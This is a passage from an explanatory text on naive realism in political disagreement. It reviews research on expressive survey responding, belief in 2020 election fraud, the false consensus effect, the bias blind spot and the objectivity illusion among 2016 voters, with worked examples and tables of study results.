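Suppose a Democrat doesn't know the unemployment rate under Bush. She may reason that Republicans manage the economy badly, so the rate must be high, and stop there. If she could earn $2 for a correct answer, she might think longer and remember a news report that the rate was fairly low. Her first answer was biased, but she wasn't lying. Political scientists call this congenial inference, and paying for correct answers would reduce it just as it would reduce lying.

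If the Democrat was lying, the unpaid survey exaggerated what she believed. If she was inferring an answer that suited her politics, the survey may have captured fairly well how she judges the economy in everyday life, where nobody pays her to be accurate. A smaller partisan gap when people are paid for accuracy shows that they can give less partisan answers, but it doesn't show that they already believed those answers.

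Payment also gives people a reason to look up the answers. Prior and colleagues limited the time for each question to discourage this, and their results changed little when they left out the slowest answers.

A more serious problem arises when respondents don't trust the same authorities as the researchers. If university researchers offer money for correct answers, a man convinced that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election may guess that they will count "no fraud" as correct, and say so to collect the money. The researchers would then conclude that people like him give insincere answers when they aren't paid, even though his paid answer was the insincere one. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, therefore avoided paying for answers about the fraud itself. The problem is less serious for questions about an official statistic, since even someone who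 distrusts the official unemployment rate can say what it is.

### Belief in a stolen election

Graham and Yair tested whether people who said that fraud had cost Trump the 2020 election really believed it. In one survey, they asked some respondents to set their feelings aside and say what they believed to be true. The scale ran from 0 (Joe Biden would definitely have won anyway) to 1 (he definitely won only because of fraud). Republicans averaged 0.404 without the request, and the request lowered this by just 0.005. A stronger version of the request, which mentioned that people sometimes choose answers they don't believe, also made no significant difference.

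In a list experiment, respondents say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. A randomly chosen group gets a list without the sensitive statement. If the average were 2.4 with the statement and 2.0 without it, about 40 per cent of people would agree with it, but the researchers couldn't tell which people. This method also gave no sign that people were pretending to believe in the fraud.

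People may also give a misleading answer because a survey doesn't ask the question they want to answer. A diner who enjoyed the food but hated the service may rate the food poorly if they can't rate the service. Graham and Yair let respondents express related feelings about the election, but this again made no significant difference to how many endorsed the fraud claim. In all five of these tests, the estimated effect among Republicans was no more than two percentage points.

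Partisans often classify opinions they agree with as facts. This may not always be naive realism, because some of them may only be saying that they agree. Graham reports in *Less Partisan but No More Competent* that their answers become less partisan, but no more accurate, when they can first say whether they agree with the statement.

Requests and lists might be too weak to stop people from lying for their side, so Graham and Yair also used bets. Trump's allies had predicted that evidence of fraud would keep him in office in January 2021, and later that it would return him to office that August. Respondents could bet on whether he would be president on those dates. Events would settle the bets, so nobody could gain by guessing what the researchers believed. In November 2020, about 80 per cent of the Republicans who predicted that Trump would overturn the result appeared sincere. In July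 2021, over 90 per cent of those who predicted his return did.

The bets are less direct evidence about the fraud claim, since someone could sincerely believe in the fraud and still expect the courts to ignore it. The participants were volunteers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so they may not represent all Republicans. But the different methods gave quite similar results, and Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies?*, had already found little expressive responding about political rumours, including the rumour among Republicans that Obama is a Muslim.

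People can sincerely believe a claim without being sure of it. Those who endorsed the fraud claim were about evenly split between people who were confident it was true and people who thought it was only probably true. A yes-or-no poll would not distinguish the two groups.

### Forecasts of the economy in 2025

In November 2024, Democrats rated the American economy much more highly than Republicans did. By April 2025, with Trump back in office, Republicans rated it more highly. Earlier reversals of this kind had led some researchers to suspect that people were just expressing support for their own president rather than reporting what they believed.

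Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, describes how the political scientist Matthew Graham tested whether people believe the partisan economic views they report. In April and May 2025, he asked more than 2,800 adults to predict economic growth, unemployment and inflation before the official figures came out, and offered some of them $2 for a correct prediction. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without payment and 0.38 with it, a drop small enough to be due to chance. People who could earn the money also spent longer on the questions and looked up more information. The results count against the explanation that people were lying about their views, and against the idea that the parties would agree if people tried harder.

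Payment made a much larger difference in an experiment that ran over several waves around the 2024 election, reducing the partisan gap in expected inflation by about 70 per cent. It isn't clear why the two results differ so much. In Graham's survey, people's answers about inflation were less stable than their answers about growth, so they may have weaker opinions about inflation and be readier to change their answers to suit the situation.

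### How much disagreement remains

In a Pew Research Center survey of 9,482 American adults in March 2025, 80 per cent said that Republican and Democratic voters not only disagree about policies but also cannot agree on basic facts, while 18 per cent said they can agree on basic facts (Shearer, 2025, *Most Americans say Republican and Democratic voters cannot agree on basic facts*). Democrats (83 per cent) and Republicans (79 per cent) gave similar answers. In 2016, 81 per cent said the same of Trump's and Hillary Clinton's supporters.

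Pew asked people who saw no agreement on basic facts about two possible reasons for it. Of these, 67 per cent said that interpreting the same information differently was a major reason, and 53 per cent said that getting different information was. A naive realist about politics could also give the first answer, because someone who thinks that his own party reads the information correctly and the other party twists it would say that the two interpret it differently.

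The measured gaps are smaller than the Pew answers suggest. Across 44 American studies, the average Democrat and the average Republican were about 19 points apart on a 100-point scale, even though researchers had mostly chosen questions they expected to divide the parties. Payments, requests for honesty and similar methods reduced this to about 14 points. In Graham's 2025 survey, the gap was 0.44 standard deviations. If both parties' answers followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen Republican would be more optimistic than a randomly chosen Democrat only about 62 per cent of the time.

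This suggests that "cannot agree on basic facts" is too sweeping. People tend to overestimate the distance between the parties, which may be partly why they make this claim. But the public could still be right, because the parties could be close on most questions and far apart on the few that people argue about.

On average, about three-quarters of the measured gap survives these tests. The share that reflects sincere disagreement could be lower, because a small payment or a polite request may not stop everyone from giving answers they don't believe. It could also be higher, because payment can change answers that people sincerely believe. The share also varies by topic, from almost all of the gap in Graham's forecasts to less than a third in the other experiment's inflation forecasts. If the average held for the 54-point gap over whether Renee Good's car touched an agent, about 40 points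 would remain. Some of the people behind that remaining gap would probably be unsure of their answers, as were half of those who endorsed the fraud claim.

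## Why people expect others to see things their way

People who believe their own side's version of the facts tend to think that any reasonable person with the same information would agree. This expectation, one of Ross and Ward's three tenets, overlooks that people can interpret the same event differently. Anna's judgment of the manager depends on how she interpreted one remark, and Ben will share it only if he interpreted the remark the same way. To predict his reaction well, she would have to allow for the chance that he didn't. Most researchers studying this tenet test whether people make that allowance and how inaccurate their predictions are when they don't.

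### The tapping study

For her Stanford doctoral thesis, *The rocky road from actions to intentions*, Newton (1990) had people tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* (2021) gives the commonly quoted figures. Tappers predicted that listeners would name half the songs, but listeners named only 3 out of 120 (2.5 per cent).

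Someone tapping "Happy Birthday" hears the tune in her head, while the listener hears a series of knocks that could belong to many songs. The tapper knows that the listener hasn't been told the title, but she misjudges how much of the song is only in her head.

The study is famous mostly through retellings and has no well-known large replication, but experiments with other tasks support the general idea. The University of Chicago's *All research* page describes speakers trying to convey one meaning of an ambiguous sentence, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle." A speaker who means that the man is on the bicycle "hears" a clear pause after "woman", but the listener does not. Most speakers overestimated how well listeners had understood them, and close friends did so even more.

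People often have difficulty imagining the view of someone who knows less than they do, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) reports four experiments in which people studied trivia questions and then estimated how many novices would know the answers. Their own knowledge influenced their estimates. *Political polarization* (Beattie and Beattie, 2023) describes an earlier market experiment in which traders lost money because they acted as if others knew what only they had been told. Payment and practice reduced the error by only about half, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

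The tapping study is only an analogy for Anna and Ben's disagreement, because a tapper knows what the tune is and the listener doesn't, whereas Anna and Ben heard the same words. Research on how people estimate the popularity of their own choices is closer to their case.

### The false consensus effect

In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) gave each of 320 Stanford students one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one story, a man outside a supermarket asks what you think of the shop, then reveals that he has filmed your praise and wants to use it in a television advertisement. Students estimated how many of their peers would make each choice and said what they would do themselves.

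| Choice | Share who chose it | Average estimate by those who chose it | Average estimate by those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the supermarket use the film | 66% | 76% | 57% |
| Write a term paper alone, not in a group | 80% | 67% | 46% |
| Pay a speeding fine instead of contesting it | 46% | 72% | 52% |
| Vote to cut back the space programme | 40% | 48% | 39% |

In every story, students thought a choice was more common if they had made it themselves. This difference is the false consensus effect. The name is slightly misleading, because people can show the effect without thinking that most others agree with them, or even without overestimating how many do. Students who refused to let the supermarket use the film still thought that most people would allow it. Those who preferred to write alone estimated that 67 per cent would do the same, when 80 per cent did.

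Ross and colleagues also tested a real choice rather than a hypothetical one, asking 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students who agreed estimated on average that 62 per cent of others would agree too, while those who refused estimated 33 per cent. Refusers also drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who had agreed than of someone who had refused. A choice seems to need more explaining when you expect most people to make the opposite one.

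The false consensus effect has replicated very well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) gave the supermarket story to 7,205 people. Those who would allow the film estimated that 69 per cent of others would too, while those who would refuse estimated 43 per cent. The speeding story, given to 7,827 people, produced estimates of 72 and 49 per cent. Both differences were at least as large as the originals. *False Consensus Effect* (Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári) cites a 1985 analysis of 115 tests that found a moderate effect overall.

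The false consensus effect also appears outside the United States. *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect* (Choi and Cha, 2019) compared 70 American students with 53 Korean students. Americans who expected their country to have a female president within ten years thought 46 per cent of students agreed, while those who did not expect it put the figure at 22 per cent. Among the Koreans, the estimates were 56 and 17 per cent. In these small samples, the effect was generally stronger among the Koreans, though not for questions about personal traits.

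### How much room a question leaves

Ross and colleagues suggested several causes that don't involve construal. People may want to think of their choices as normal. They also mix with people like themselves, so they see a biased sample of opinion. Finally, their own choice comes to mind more easily than the alternative.

People may expect others to choose as they do because they imagine everyone facing the situation as they picture it. The supermarket story doesn't say what the man with the camera was like. A reader who imagines a pushy salesman will refuse, and will expect others to refuse, because she imagines them facing the same salesman. Another reader pictures someone friendly and expects most people to say yes. Each may be right about what people would do in the situation she has in mind.

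Thomas Gilovich tested this explanation in 1990. If it is right, the effect should be larger for questions that are more open to interpretation. He had judges rate questions from Ross and colleagues' studies for openness to interpretation, and the effect was larger for the more open ones. He also asked people whether they preferred the music of the 1960s or the 1980s, and which music they had been thinking of. People on the two sides tended to have different examples in mind, so they were not comparing the same two things, which is what Asch meant by a "different object of judgment."

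The original answers show the pattern, with exceptions. Ross and colleagues had asked 80 students to describe themselves and to estimate how many college students fitted each description. Eye colour needs little interpretation, and brown-eyed students estimated that 58 per cent of students had brown eyes, while blue-eyed students estimated 55 per cent, a gap of about four points before rounding. It is much less clear who counts as a supporter of women's liberation. Supporters estimated that 57 per cent of students were supporters, and other students estimated 33 per cent. But students who preferred brown bread thought that 53 per cent of students did too, while those who preferred white bread put the figure at 37 per cent. It is hard to see how the two groups could have interpreted bread differently. Perhaps they ate with friends who had similar tastes.

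Political questions are also very open to interpretation, and friends tend to agree on them, so a correlation across questions can't fully separate the two causes. The music answers are more direct evidence for construal because they show that people were thinking of different things.

### Whether it is rational to use oneself as evidence

The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected that the false consensus effect may not be an error, because your own choice is evidence about what other people choose. If you know nothing else about how students respond to a request to wear a sandwich board, learning that one student agreed should raise your estimate of how many would, even if that student is you.

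Bayes' rule shows how large the effect can reasonably be. Suppose that your background knowledge is worth as much as having watched n people choose, a of whom agreed. You then count yourself as one more person:

estimate if you agree = (a + 1) / (n + 1)

estimate if you refuse = a / (n + 1)

difference = 1 / (n + 1)

Someone who starts out thinking that every possible percentage is equally likely should estimate as if she had already seen two people choose, one of whom agreed. Adding her own choice, she should estimate 67 per cent if she agrees and 33 per cent if she refuses, which is close to what the students with the sandwich boards estimated. Across the four stories, the estimates of people who made opposite choices differed by about 17 points on average. That difference would be reasonable for people whose background knowledge was equivalent to about five observed choices, so the effect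 can be large without anyone reasoning badly.

The best answer to Dawes is that your own choice should count for no more than anyone else's. Suppose a student who started with n = 2 learns what 20 randomly chosen students did. Her n rises to 22, so her own choice should now move her estimate by only about four points. In experiments, people who received this kind of statistical information about others still leaned towards their own answers.

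Another approach is to compare people's estimates of agreement with the actual level. People who sensibly treat their own views as evidence will sometimes guess too high and sometimes too low, but they shouldn't consistently overestimate agreement. *A Replication of Stern, West, and Schmitt (2014) Indicates Less False Consensus* made this comparison with 1,005 people. Liberals, moderates and conservatives all overestimated how much members of their own political group agreed with one another, with conservatives overestimating the most and liberals the least.

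So Dawes was right that a difference between two groups' estimates doesn't by itself show a bias, but people do seem to give their own choices too much weight. His argument also assumes that everyone is responding to the same situation. A student who refuses because she pictures friends laughing at her has learned something about how people respond to ridicule, but much less about how they respond when they picture half an hour of harmless fun. She will misjudge others' choices if she doesn't realise that they may picture it that way.

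### Treating one picture of a situation as certain

In 1990, Griffin, David Dunning and Ross tested whether people make this allowance when they predict behaviour. They asked students to predict, for example, how much time or money they would spend in briefly described situations, and to say how confident they were. Some students also wrote down how they pictured the missing details. The researchers then told some of these students to assume that their picture was exactly right.

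That assumption barely changed the students' confidence, though it removed a major source of doubt and should have made them more confident. They had apparently been treating their picture as certain already. They became less confident only when the researchers made them think of other ways the situation might turn out.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A student is predicting what she will spend on dinner with friends, and imagines a pizzeria. There she would spend about £15, with a standard deviation of £4. But her friends might equally well choose a smarter restaurant, where she would spend about £45, with a standard deviation of £8. The average over both is £30, and each restaurant's average is £15 away from that. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, has two parts:

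total variance = average variance within each restaurant + variance between the restaurants

total variance = (4² + 8²) / 2 + 15² = 40 + 225 = 265

The standard deviation is then about £16, four times the figure she would give if she thought only of the pizzeria. She may know well what she spends in pizzerias, but nearly all of her uncertainty comes from the choice of restaurant, which she never considered.

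The finding that the assumption made no difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small or imprecise study can miss a real difference. Students who had to list alternatives may also have guessed that they were supposed to become less sure. But we would expect both results if people don't normally think of their construal as one of several possibilities.

This explains how Anna could be too confident about Ben without being a poor judge of character. She may know exactly how Ben reacts when he thinks someone has been snubbed, but her mistake would be to assume that he thinks so in this case.

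### Deciding with half the arguments

Two people can also disagree because one of them lacks important information. *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) gives the example of a driver who honks because the car in front won't leave a stop sign. The driver in front can see a mother pushing a stroller across the road. Both drivers agree that nobody should run over pedestrians, and they would interpret the scene the same way if they could both see it, but the driver behind assumes he has seen enough.

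Gehlbach and colleagues tested this assumption with 1,261 Americans, who read about a school whose water supply was drying up. They had to recommend either merging it with another school or keeping it separate. A control group of 252 read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The others read the neutral point and the three arguments for only one side, and nobody told them there were other arguments.

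People who read only half the arguments rated the adequacy of their information, and their own competence to decide, as highly as the control group did. They were also more confident that their recommendation was the best one, averaging 71 on a 100-point scale compared with 65. Yet the arguments they read strongly influenced their recommendations. In the control group, 55 per cent favoured merging, compared with about 88 per cent of those who read only the arguments for it and about 23 per cent of those who read only the arguments against. In all three groups, people on average expected most others to make the same recommendation as they had, with group averages between 62 and 68 per cent.

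The equal ratings are less surprising than they may seem, because the adequacy scale covered whether the information was relevant, believable, important and trustworthy as well as whether there was enough of it. Three good arguments can be as relevant and believable as six, and readers could not know what the researchers had left out. Gehlbach and colleagues accept this objection, but answer that people outside the laboratory usually don't know what they are missing either. Readers might still have noticed that every argument in the article supported the same side. Their higher confidence is more telling, because reading an article with no opposing arguments should not make anyone surer that none exist.

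Half of the people with one-sided articles then read the missing arguments. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that they would stick to their first recommendation, but as a group their recommendations ended up indistinguishable from the control group's. Of all those who had now read both sides, 52 per cent favoured merging. That figure means little by itself, because the two groups' opposite leanings would have averaged about 55 per cent even before the second article. The share who changed their minds, roughly a third of each group, is more informative. If almost all of them switched away from the side they had read first, about 52 per cent of one group and 55 per cent of the other would have ended up favouring merging. Average confidence also fell, from 71 to 67.

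These people had no stake in an imaginary school and had probably never thought about the question before. Their responses show that sharing information can bring people together when missing information divided them, but not that it will do so when people already have strong opinions or interpret the same information differently.

People may also overestimate what their opponents have heard. Beattie and Beattie asked 449 people in Hong Kong and 201 in the United States who was likely to have heard of news stories from outlets popular with one political side or the other. In both places, partisans overestimated how familiar their own side's stories were to their opponents. The samples were far from representative, since the researchers recruited the Hong Kong participants at protests and only 49 of them were on the pro-establishment side. Still, the finding suggests that people can miss the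 news their opponents follow and also wrongly assume that their opponents have heard the news they follow themselves.

### Lieberman's account

These experiments don't explain why people fail to notice that they are construing anything. The neuroscientist Matthew Lieberman offered an explanation in *Seeing minds, matter, and meaning* (2022). He argues that many construals are "coherent effortless experiences", and calls having them "CEEing", a pun on "seeing". Anna experiences the words, the tone and Tom's face together as a snub, without first considering what the words might mean.

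A coherent interpretation is convincing because all the details seem to fit it, so nothing prompts a person to doubt it. The colours of the dress are convincing for a similar reason. People also tend to trust what comes to them without effort. Someone who has spent ten minutes on a long sum knows that she might have made a mistake and that another person could get a different answer. But when she simply sees that a remark is rude, she has no memory of working anything out, so she assumes that everyone else could see it too.

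Lieberman links these experiences to a region he calls the "gestalt cortex", which lies towards the back of the brain between the areas that handle sight, sound and touch. Some of the best evidence that construal shows up in brain activity comes from an experiment that Yaara Yeshurun and colleagues published in 2017. Two groups heard the same story, based on one by J. D. Salinger, about a husband who suspects his wife. The researchers had told one group that she was having an affair and the other that her husband was paranoid. In several brain areas, activity was more alike within each group than between the groups. This shows that people who construe a story differently process it differently, but not that the construal felt effortless or that anyone mistook it for fact.

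Welborn, Dieffenbach and Lieberman (2023), in *Default egocentrism*, looked more directly at what people expect others to think. They scanned the brains of students at the University of California, Los Angeles, while the students rated their own support for 30 political and social issues and estimated that of an ordinary student there. On average, the estimates were 11 points out of 100 too close to the students' own views. The researchers also trained a computer program on brain activity from when students rated their own views, to tell whether they supported, opposed or were neutral about an issue. The program could then classify the views students attributed to others with better than chance accuracy. The more the brain activity for the two kinds of rating overlapped, the more similar students thought others' views were to their own.

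Only 23 students provided usable scans. The shared activity might also reflect something general, such as the idea of being in favour, which people would need when thinking about anyone's opinion. And the scans covered a network that is active when people think about themselves and others, which is not the same as Lieberman's gestalt cortex. His account fits what people report about their experience, and it would explain why they so rarely allow for their own construal. The brain evidence is compatible with his account, but so far gives little reason to prefer it to other explanations.

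## How people explain those who disagree with them

Anna told Ben how long Tom had waited. When that didn't change Ben's mind, she began to suspect that his hopes of promotion were distorting his judgment. She might first have decided that he hadn't thought it through, and gone over the argument with him again. Once she suspects bias, Ben can say very little in his own defence, because she will attribute his arguments to ambition.

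There is little direct evidence that people move from missing information to poor reasoning to bias in that order, though it is plausible because they can test the first two explanations by talking to each other. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) argue in *The Bias Blind Spot* that people most often end up blaming bias, but their studies did not test this. To test it, researchers would have to ask the same people to explain a disagreement after each failed attempt to persuade.

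In a long-running dispute, people seem to hold all three explanations at once. Shortly before the 2016 American election, supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton said that the other side knew little, had not thought carefully and was following its own interests. They may have moved from one explanation to the next years earlier, or people may not adopt them in any fixed order.

People can also blame an opponent's personality, such as selfishness or aggressiveness. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross suspect that charges of bias are especially common in politics, where people can attribute almost any opinion to self-interest, peer pressure or slanted media. Any of these explanations may be right in a particular case. In the experiment about the imaginary school, for example, some people lacked information and changed their minds once they had it.

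### The bias blind spot

People are usually less suspicious of their own opinions than of other people's. Pronin and her colleagues called this difference the bias blind spot. As she explains in Hidden Brain's *Mind Reading 2.0*, a blind spot is the one place where you can't see something you see all around you.

In their first survey, 24 Stanford students read about eight well-documented biases and rated how strongly they and the average American showed each one, from 1 to 9. The descriptions avoided the word "bias". One described the tendency to take credit for successes but blame failures on circumstances. On average, the students rated themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75.

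Stanford students might really reason better than the average American, so a second survey asked 30 of them to compare themselves with their classmates. They still rated themselves as less biased, though the gap shrank from 1.44 points to 0.80. The class as a whole can't be less biased than its own average, although any one student might be.

The same students did not claim to be better than their classmates at avoiding procrastination, stage fright or unrealistic deadlines. Pronin and colleagues think people admit to these failings because they can't help noticing them. Someone who puts off writing an essay knows she is doing it, but she probably wouldn't notice that liking an essay's author had made her mark it generously.

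A third survey, of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport, was meant to separate this explanation from simple vanity. Six psychology students had rated a longer list of biases for how aware people become of them and how badly they reflect on a person. Travellers thought they were less prone than other travellers to the biases that people rarely notice (by 0.53 points), but not to the ones people usually notice (0.04 points). However, the rarely noticed biases also tended to be more embarrassing, so vanity could still explain much of the difference.

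A later team repeated the second survey with 45 students in Hong Kong and two groups of Americans, of 303 and 621 people. The blind spot appeared in all three samples, at 0.75, 1.15 and 1.80 points. But both American groups also thought they were less prone than others to procrastination and the other everyday failings, by 0.52 and 0.73 points. The original survey was probably too small to detect this. The gap was larger for biases, though, which suggests that noticing a fault reduces the blind spot but doesn't remove it.

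People other than students have the blind spot too. *Developing the Bias Blind Spot* found it in children as young as seven. Scientists surveyed for *Biases in ecological research* thought their own studies had a much lower risk of bias than other people's. People also tend to think they are less prejudiced than others. In *A Meta‐Analysis of Self–Other Differences in Prejudice*, Narciso, Mendonça and Mata put the average difference at 0.71 standard deviations, though it varied enormously between studies.

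### Denying a bias just after showing it

Pronin and colleagues also tested whether people would admit to a bias they had just shown. They asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with the average Stanford student on six qualities, including dependability and selfishness. Overall, 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70 to 80 per cent of people do this, and said how the most accurate and objective measures available would rate them. Only 24 per cent of the 79 said the measures would rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves, while 63 per cent said the same and 13 per cent said more favourably. Some of them may have been right, but 79 out of 91 students can hardly all be better than average. When the later team asked 621 Americans the same question, only 18 per cent expected a less favourable rating.

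In another experiment, 20 pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence. The experimenter told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well, and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the pairs, the student who had supposedly done well thought the test was more valid. Everyone then read about people's tendency to trust tests they do well on, and judged how much each student's score had influenced that student's opinion of the test. In those 15 pairs, students rated the influence on their partner at 4.30 on a seven-point scale and the influence on themselves at 3.57.

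Almost all of this difference came from the successful students, who rated their partners at 5.00 and themselves at 3.67. Students who had failed rated their partners at 3.60 and themselves at 3.40. Perhaps someone who fails a test and then dismisses it looks more obviously biased than someone who passes and praises it. Answers to a second question, about whether the opinions were "self-protective", did not differ significantly. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for the blind spot than the surveys, which later researchers have repeated with far more people.

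### Searching one's own thoughts

Suppose Anna wonders whether last spring's quarrel is influencing her opinion of the manager. She remembers the manager's words and tone at the meeting, and Tom's face. She finds no wish for revenge, so she concludes that her judgment is fair. She can't search Ben's thoughts this way. She knows only that he wants a promotion and has defended the person who can give him one, which looks to her like bias.

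Psychologists call this misplaced trust in looking inward the introspection illusion. Biases often work without any conscious trace, so a person who searches her thoughts will probably find nothing whether she is biased or not. Suppose that a biased person finds nothing 90 per cent of the time and an unbiased person 95 per cent of the time. (These numbers are invented.) If Anna started out thinking there was an even chance that the quarrel was influencing her, Bayes' rule gives the probability after she finds nothing:

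0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49

Her search should barely have changed her mind, but she will feel that she has checked.

Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, found that people rely more on thoughts than on behaviour when they assess bias in themselves, but not when they assess it in others. Anna has a reason for doing this, because she has access to her own thoughts and not to Ben's. Her thoughts would be the best evidence of whether she had meant to be rude to someone, and they are poor evidence only of influences she isn't conscious of. But if Ben tells her that he has examined his motives and that promotion has nothing to do with it, she will probably not believe him, although she has just accepted the same kind of evidence about herself.

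People may think they are being objective even when they know their method is biased. Pacific Standard's *What, Me Biased?* describes two experiments by Katherine Hansen, Pronin and colleagues, in which 74 Princeton students and 85 online participants rated the artistic merit of 80 paintings. The researchers told half of them to note the artist's name. Participants acknowledged that this was a biased way to judge a painting, but still tended to see their ratings as objective.

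The introspection illusion doesn't explain every case, since people sometimes know they are biased and approve of it, as a father might when he judges his daughter's school play. And Anna may never search her thoughts at all. Pronin's 2007 review, *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, counts naive realism as a separate source of the blind spot. If Anna is convinced that her opinion follows from what happened, she has no reason to look for a bias behind it, but Ben's disagreement gives her a reason to look for one behind his.

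### Trump and Clinton supporters in 2016

People also extend some of this trust to others on their side. Schwalbe, Cohen and Ross (2020), in *The objectivity illusion and voter polarization in the 2016 presidential election*, studied the belief that one's own side reasons from facts while the other side is moved by bias, which they call the objectivity illusion. On the day of the first presidential debate, 870 people recruited through Mechanical Turk rated what influenced the average Trump supporter and the average Clinton supporter. The scale ran from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Three of the influences were appropriate ones, such as knowledge of facts and history, and four were sources of bias, such as propaganda. The researchers calculated:

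score for a group = average of the three appropriate influences − average of the four biases

objectivity illusion = score for one's own side − score for the other side

A group's score could lie anywhere between −6 and +6. On average, partisans gave their own side +1.24 and the other side −3.00, so the illusion averaged 4.24 points, or 1.38 standard deviations. If the individual scores followed a bell curve, about 92 per cent of partisans would have rated their own side as more objective. The average ratings were:

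| | Trump supporters on their own side | Trump supporters on the other side | Clinton supporters on their own side | Clinton supporters on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful consideration | 4.64 | 2.81 | 4.95 | 2.37 |
| What is best for the country | 5.76 | 2.87 | 5.45 | 3.25 |
| Knowledge of facts and history | 4.87 | 2.76 | 4.97 | 2.34 |
| Biased media coverage | 3.47 | 5.83 | 4.04 | 5.41 |
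| Misinformation | 3.39 | 5.78 | 3.56 | 5.97 |
| Propaganda | 3.77 | 5.64 | 3.71 | 5.95 |
| Self-interest | 4.50 | 5.40 | 4.39 | 5.61 |

Both groups favoured their own side on every influence, and by similar amounts overall, although very strong Trump supporters showed a somewhat larger illusion than very strong Clinton supporters. But neither group thought its own side was free of bias, and both rated the influence of self-interest on their allies above the midpoint of the scale. The study asked only about average supporters, and people may well have thought they were more objective than the average person on their side.

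The 125 undecided voters thought that bias outweighed good reasons on both sides, giving Trump supporters −1.93 and Clinton supporters −1.52. Naive realism would lead them to think this, because they had not chosen a candidate and so disagreed with both camps. Their ratings therefore don't show that they were neutral judges.

The average Trump supporter and the average Clinton supporter may really have differed in how well informed they were. A second study, two days before the election, reduced this problem by having about 1,700 new participants each judge a single writer. Each participant read a randomly assigned blog post supporting either Trump or Clinton. The researchers had invented both posts and tried to make them equally good. Undecided voters rated the two writers about equally (+0.24 for the Trump supporter and −0.08 for the Clinton supporter). Partisans gave the writer +2.66 if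 he supported their candidate and −1.57 if he supported the other one. The posts made different arguments, and people may have had good reasons to prefer one, but their views of the writer's knowledge and motives clearly depended on which side they were on.

### Who thought their candidate had won

Schwalbe and colleagues questioned their first group again after the first debate and after the last. The illusion was very stable over the 24 days. People's scores on the influences they rated both times correlated at 0.82, so those who started with a large illusion mostly still had one. The average fell only slightly, from 5.13 to 4.79.

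Almost all Clinton supporters (93 per cent) thought she had won the first debate, compared with 33 per cent of Trump supporters and 62 per cent of undecided voters. To see whether the illusion predicted such answers, the researchers used a statistical model to compare people one standard deviation above the average illusion with people one standard deviation below it:

| | Low illusion | High illusion |
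|---|---|---|
| Said that their candidate had won the debates | 64% | 91% |
| Switched candidates or became undecided | 15.4% | 1.1% |
| Chose a free book favouring the other candidate | 40.2% | 15.9% |

People with a larger illusion also said they would be more upset if their child married a strong supporter of the other party. As we would expect of naive realists, they were slightly more likely to write their views of the debates as facts, such as "Clinton won by a landslide", rather than begin with "I think" (a correlation of 0.16).

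Saying that your candidate won is not always a sign of bias. A Clinton supporter who thought that Clinton had won the first debate agreed with most undecided voters. The figures could also arise because committed supporters think well of their own side in every way. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore adjusted for how strongly people had supported their candidate at the start and how they had rated the two sides' personal qualities, such as honesty and warmth. Before these adjustments, each extra point of illusion was associated with a rating 0.17 points more favourable to a person's own candidate on a seven-point scale of who had won. Adjusting for strength of support reduced this to 0.11, and adjusting for both reduced it to 0.08.

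About half of the association therefore remained, but the adjustments were imperfect. The measure of support had only three levels (leaning, strong and very strong), so two people who both chose "strong" could differ a good deal in commitment. Ratings of the two sides' influences also correlated above 0.75 with ratings of their personal qualities, so both may partly measure how much a person likes one side and dislikes the other.

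The illusion also predicted whose support would grow stronger between the first and last surveys, even after the same adjustments. Schwalbe and colleagues consider this their most important finding because it suggests that feeling objective makes people more partisan over time. But the unadjusted correlation was only 0.15, so the illusion accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in how much support changed.

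These results over time come only from people who stayed to the end. Of the original 870 participants, 696 answered after the first debate and 509 after the last. The balance between Trump and Clinton supporters hardly changed, but people who watch the debates and complete three surveys probably care more about politics than those who drop out, so the two groups' opinions may have changed differently.

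Even if no one had dropped out, the study could not have shown that the illusion caused any of this, as its authors acknowledge. Someone who watched partisan television during those weeks might have started with a larger illusion but become more partisan because of the television. To test the causal claim, researchers would need to change how objective people think their side is and then see whether their support changes.

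### More stupid than evil

The columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote that conservatives think liberals are stupid and liberals think conservatives are evil. Hartman, Hester and Gray (2022), in *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, tested this by asking Americans how well 12 unflattering descriptions fitted each side. Six concerned intelligence, such as "illogical" and "can't be reasoned with", and six concerned morality, such as "have bad intentions". In one of the four studies, people in North Carolina used the descriptions to explain how each side had voted on changes to the state constitution. The average ratings, from 1 to 7, were:

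| | Opponents unintelligent | Opponents immoral | Own side unintelligent | Own side immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481 liberals and conservatives | 4.44 | 3.67 | 2.75 | 2.46 |
| 360 people in North Carolina | 4.18 | 3.19 | 2.34 | 1.88 |
| 633 Democrats and Republicans | 4.35 | 3.98 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| 176 Democrats and Republicans | 4.87 | 4.18 | 2.33 | 2.16 |

Both sides rated their opponents as more unintelligent than immoral, so Krauthammer was wrong about the difference between them. This fits the idea that people first assume that those who disagree with them have failed to understand. Hartman and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people tend to believe others, even opponents, are good deep down.

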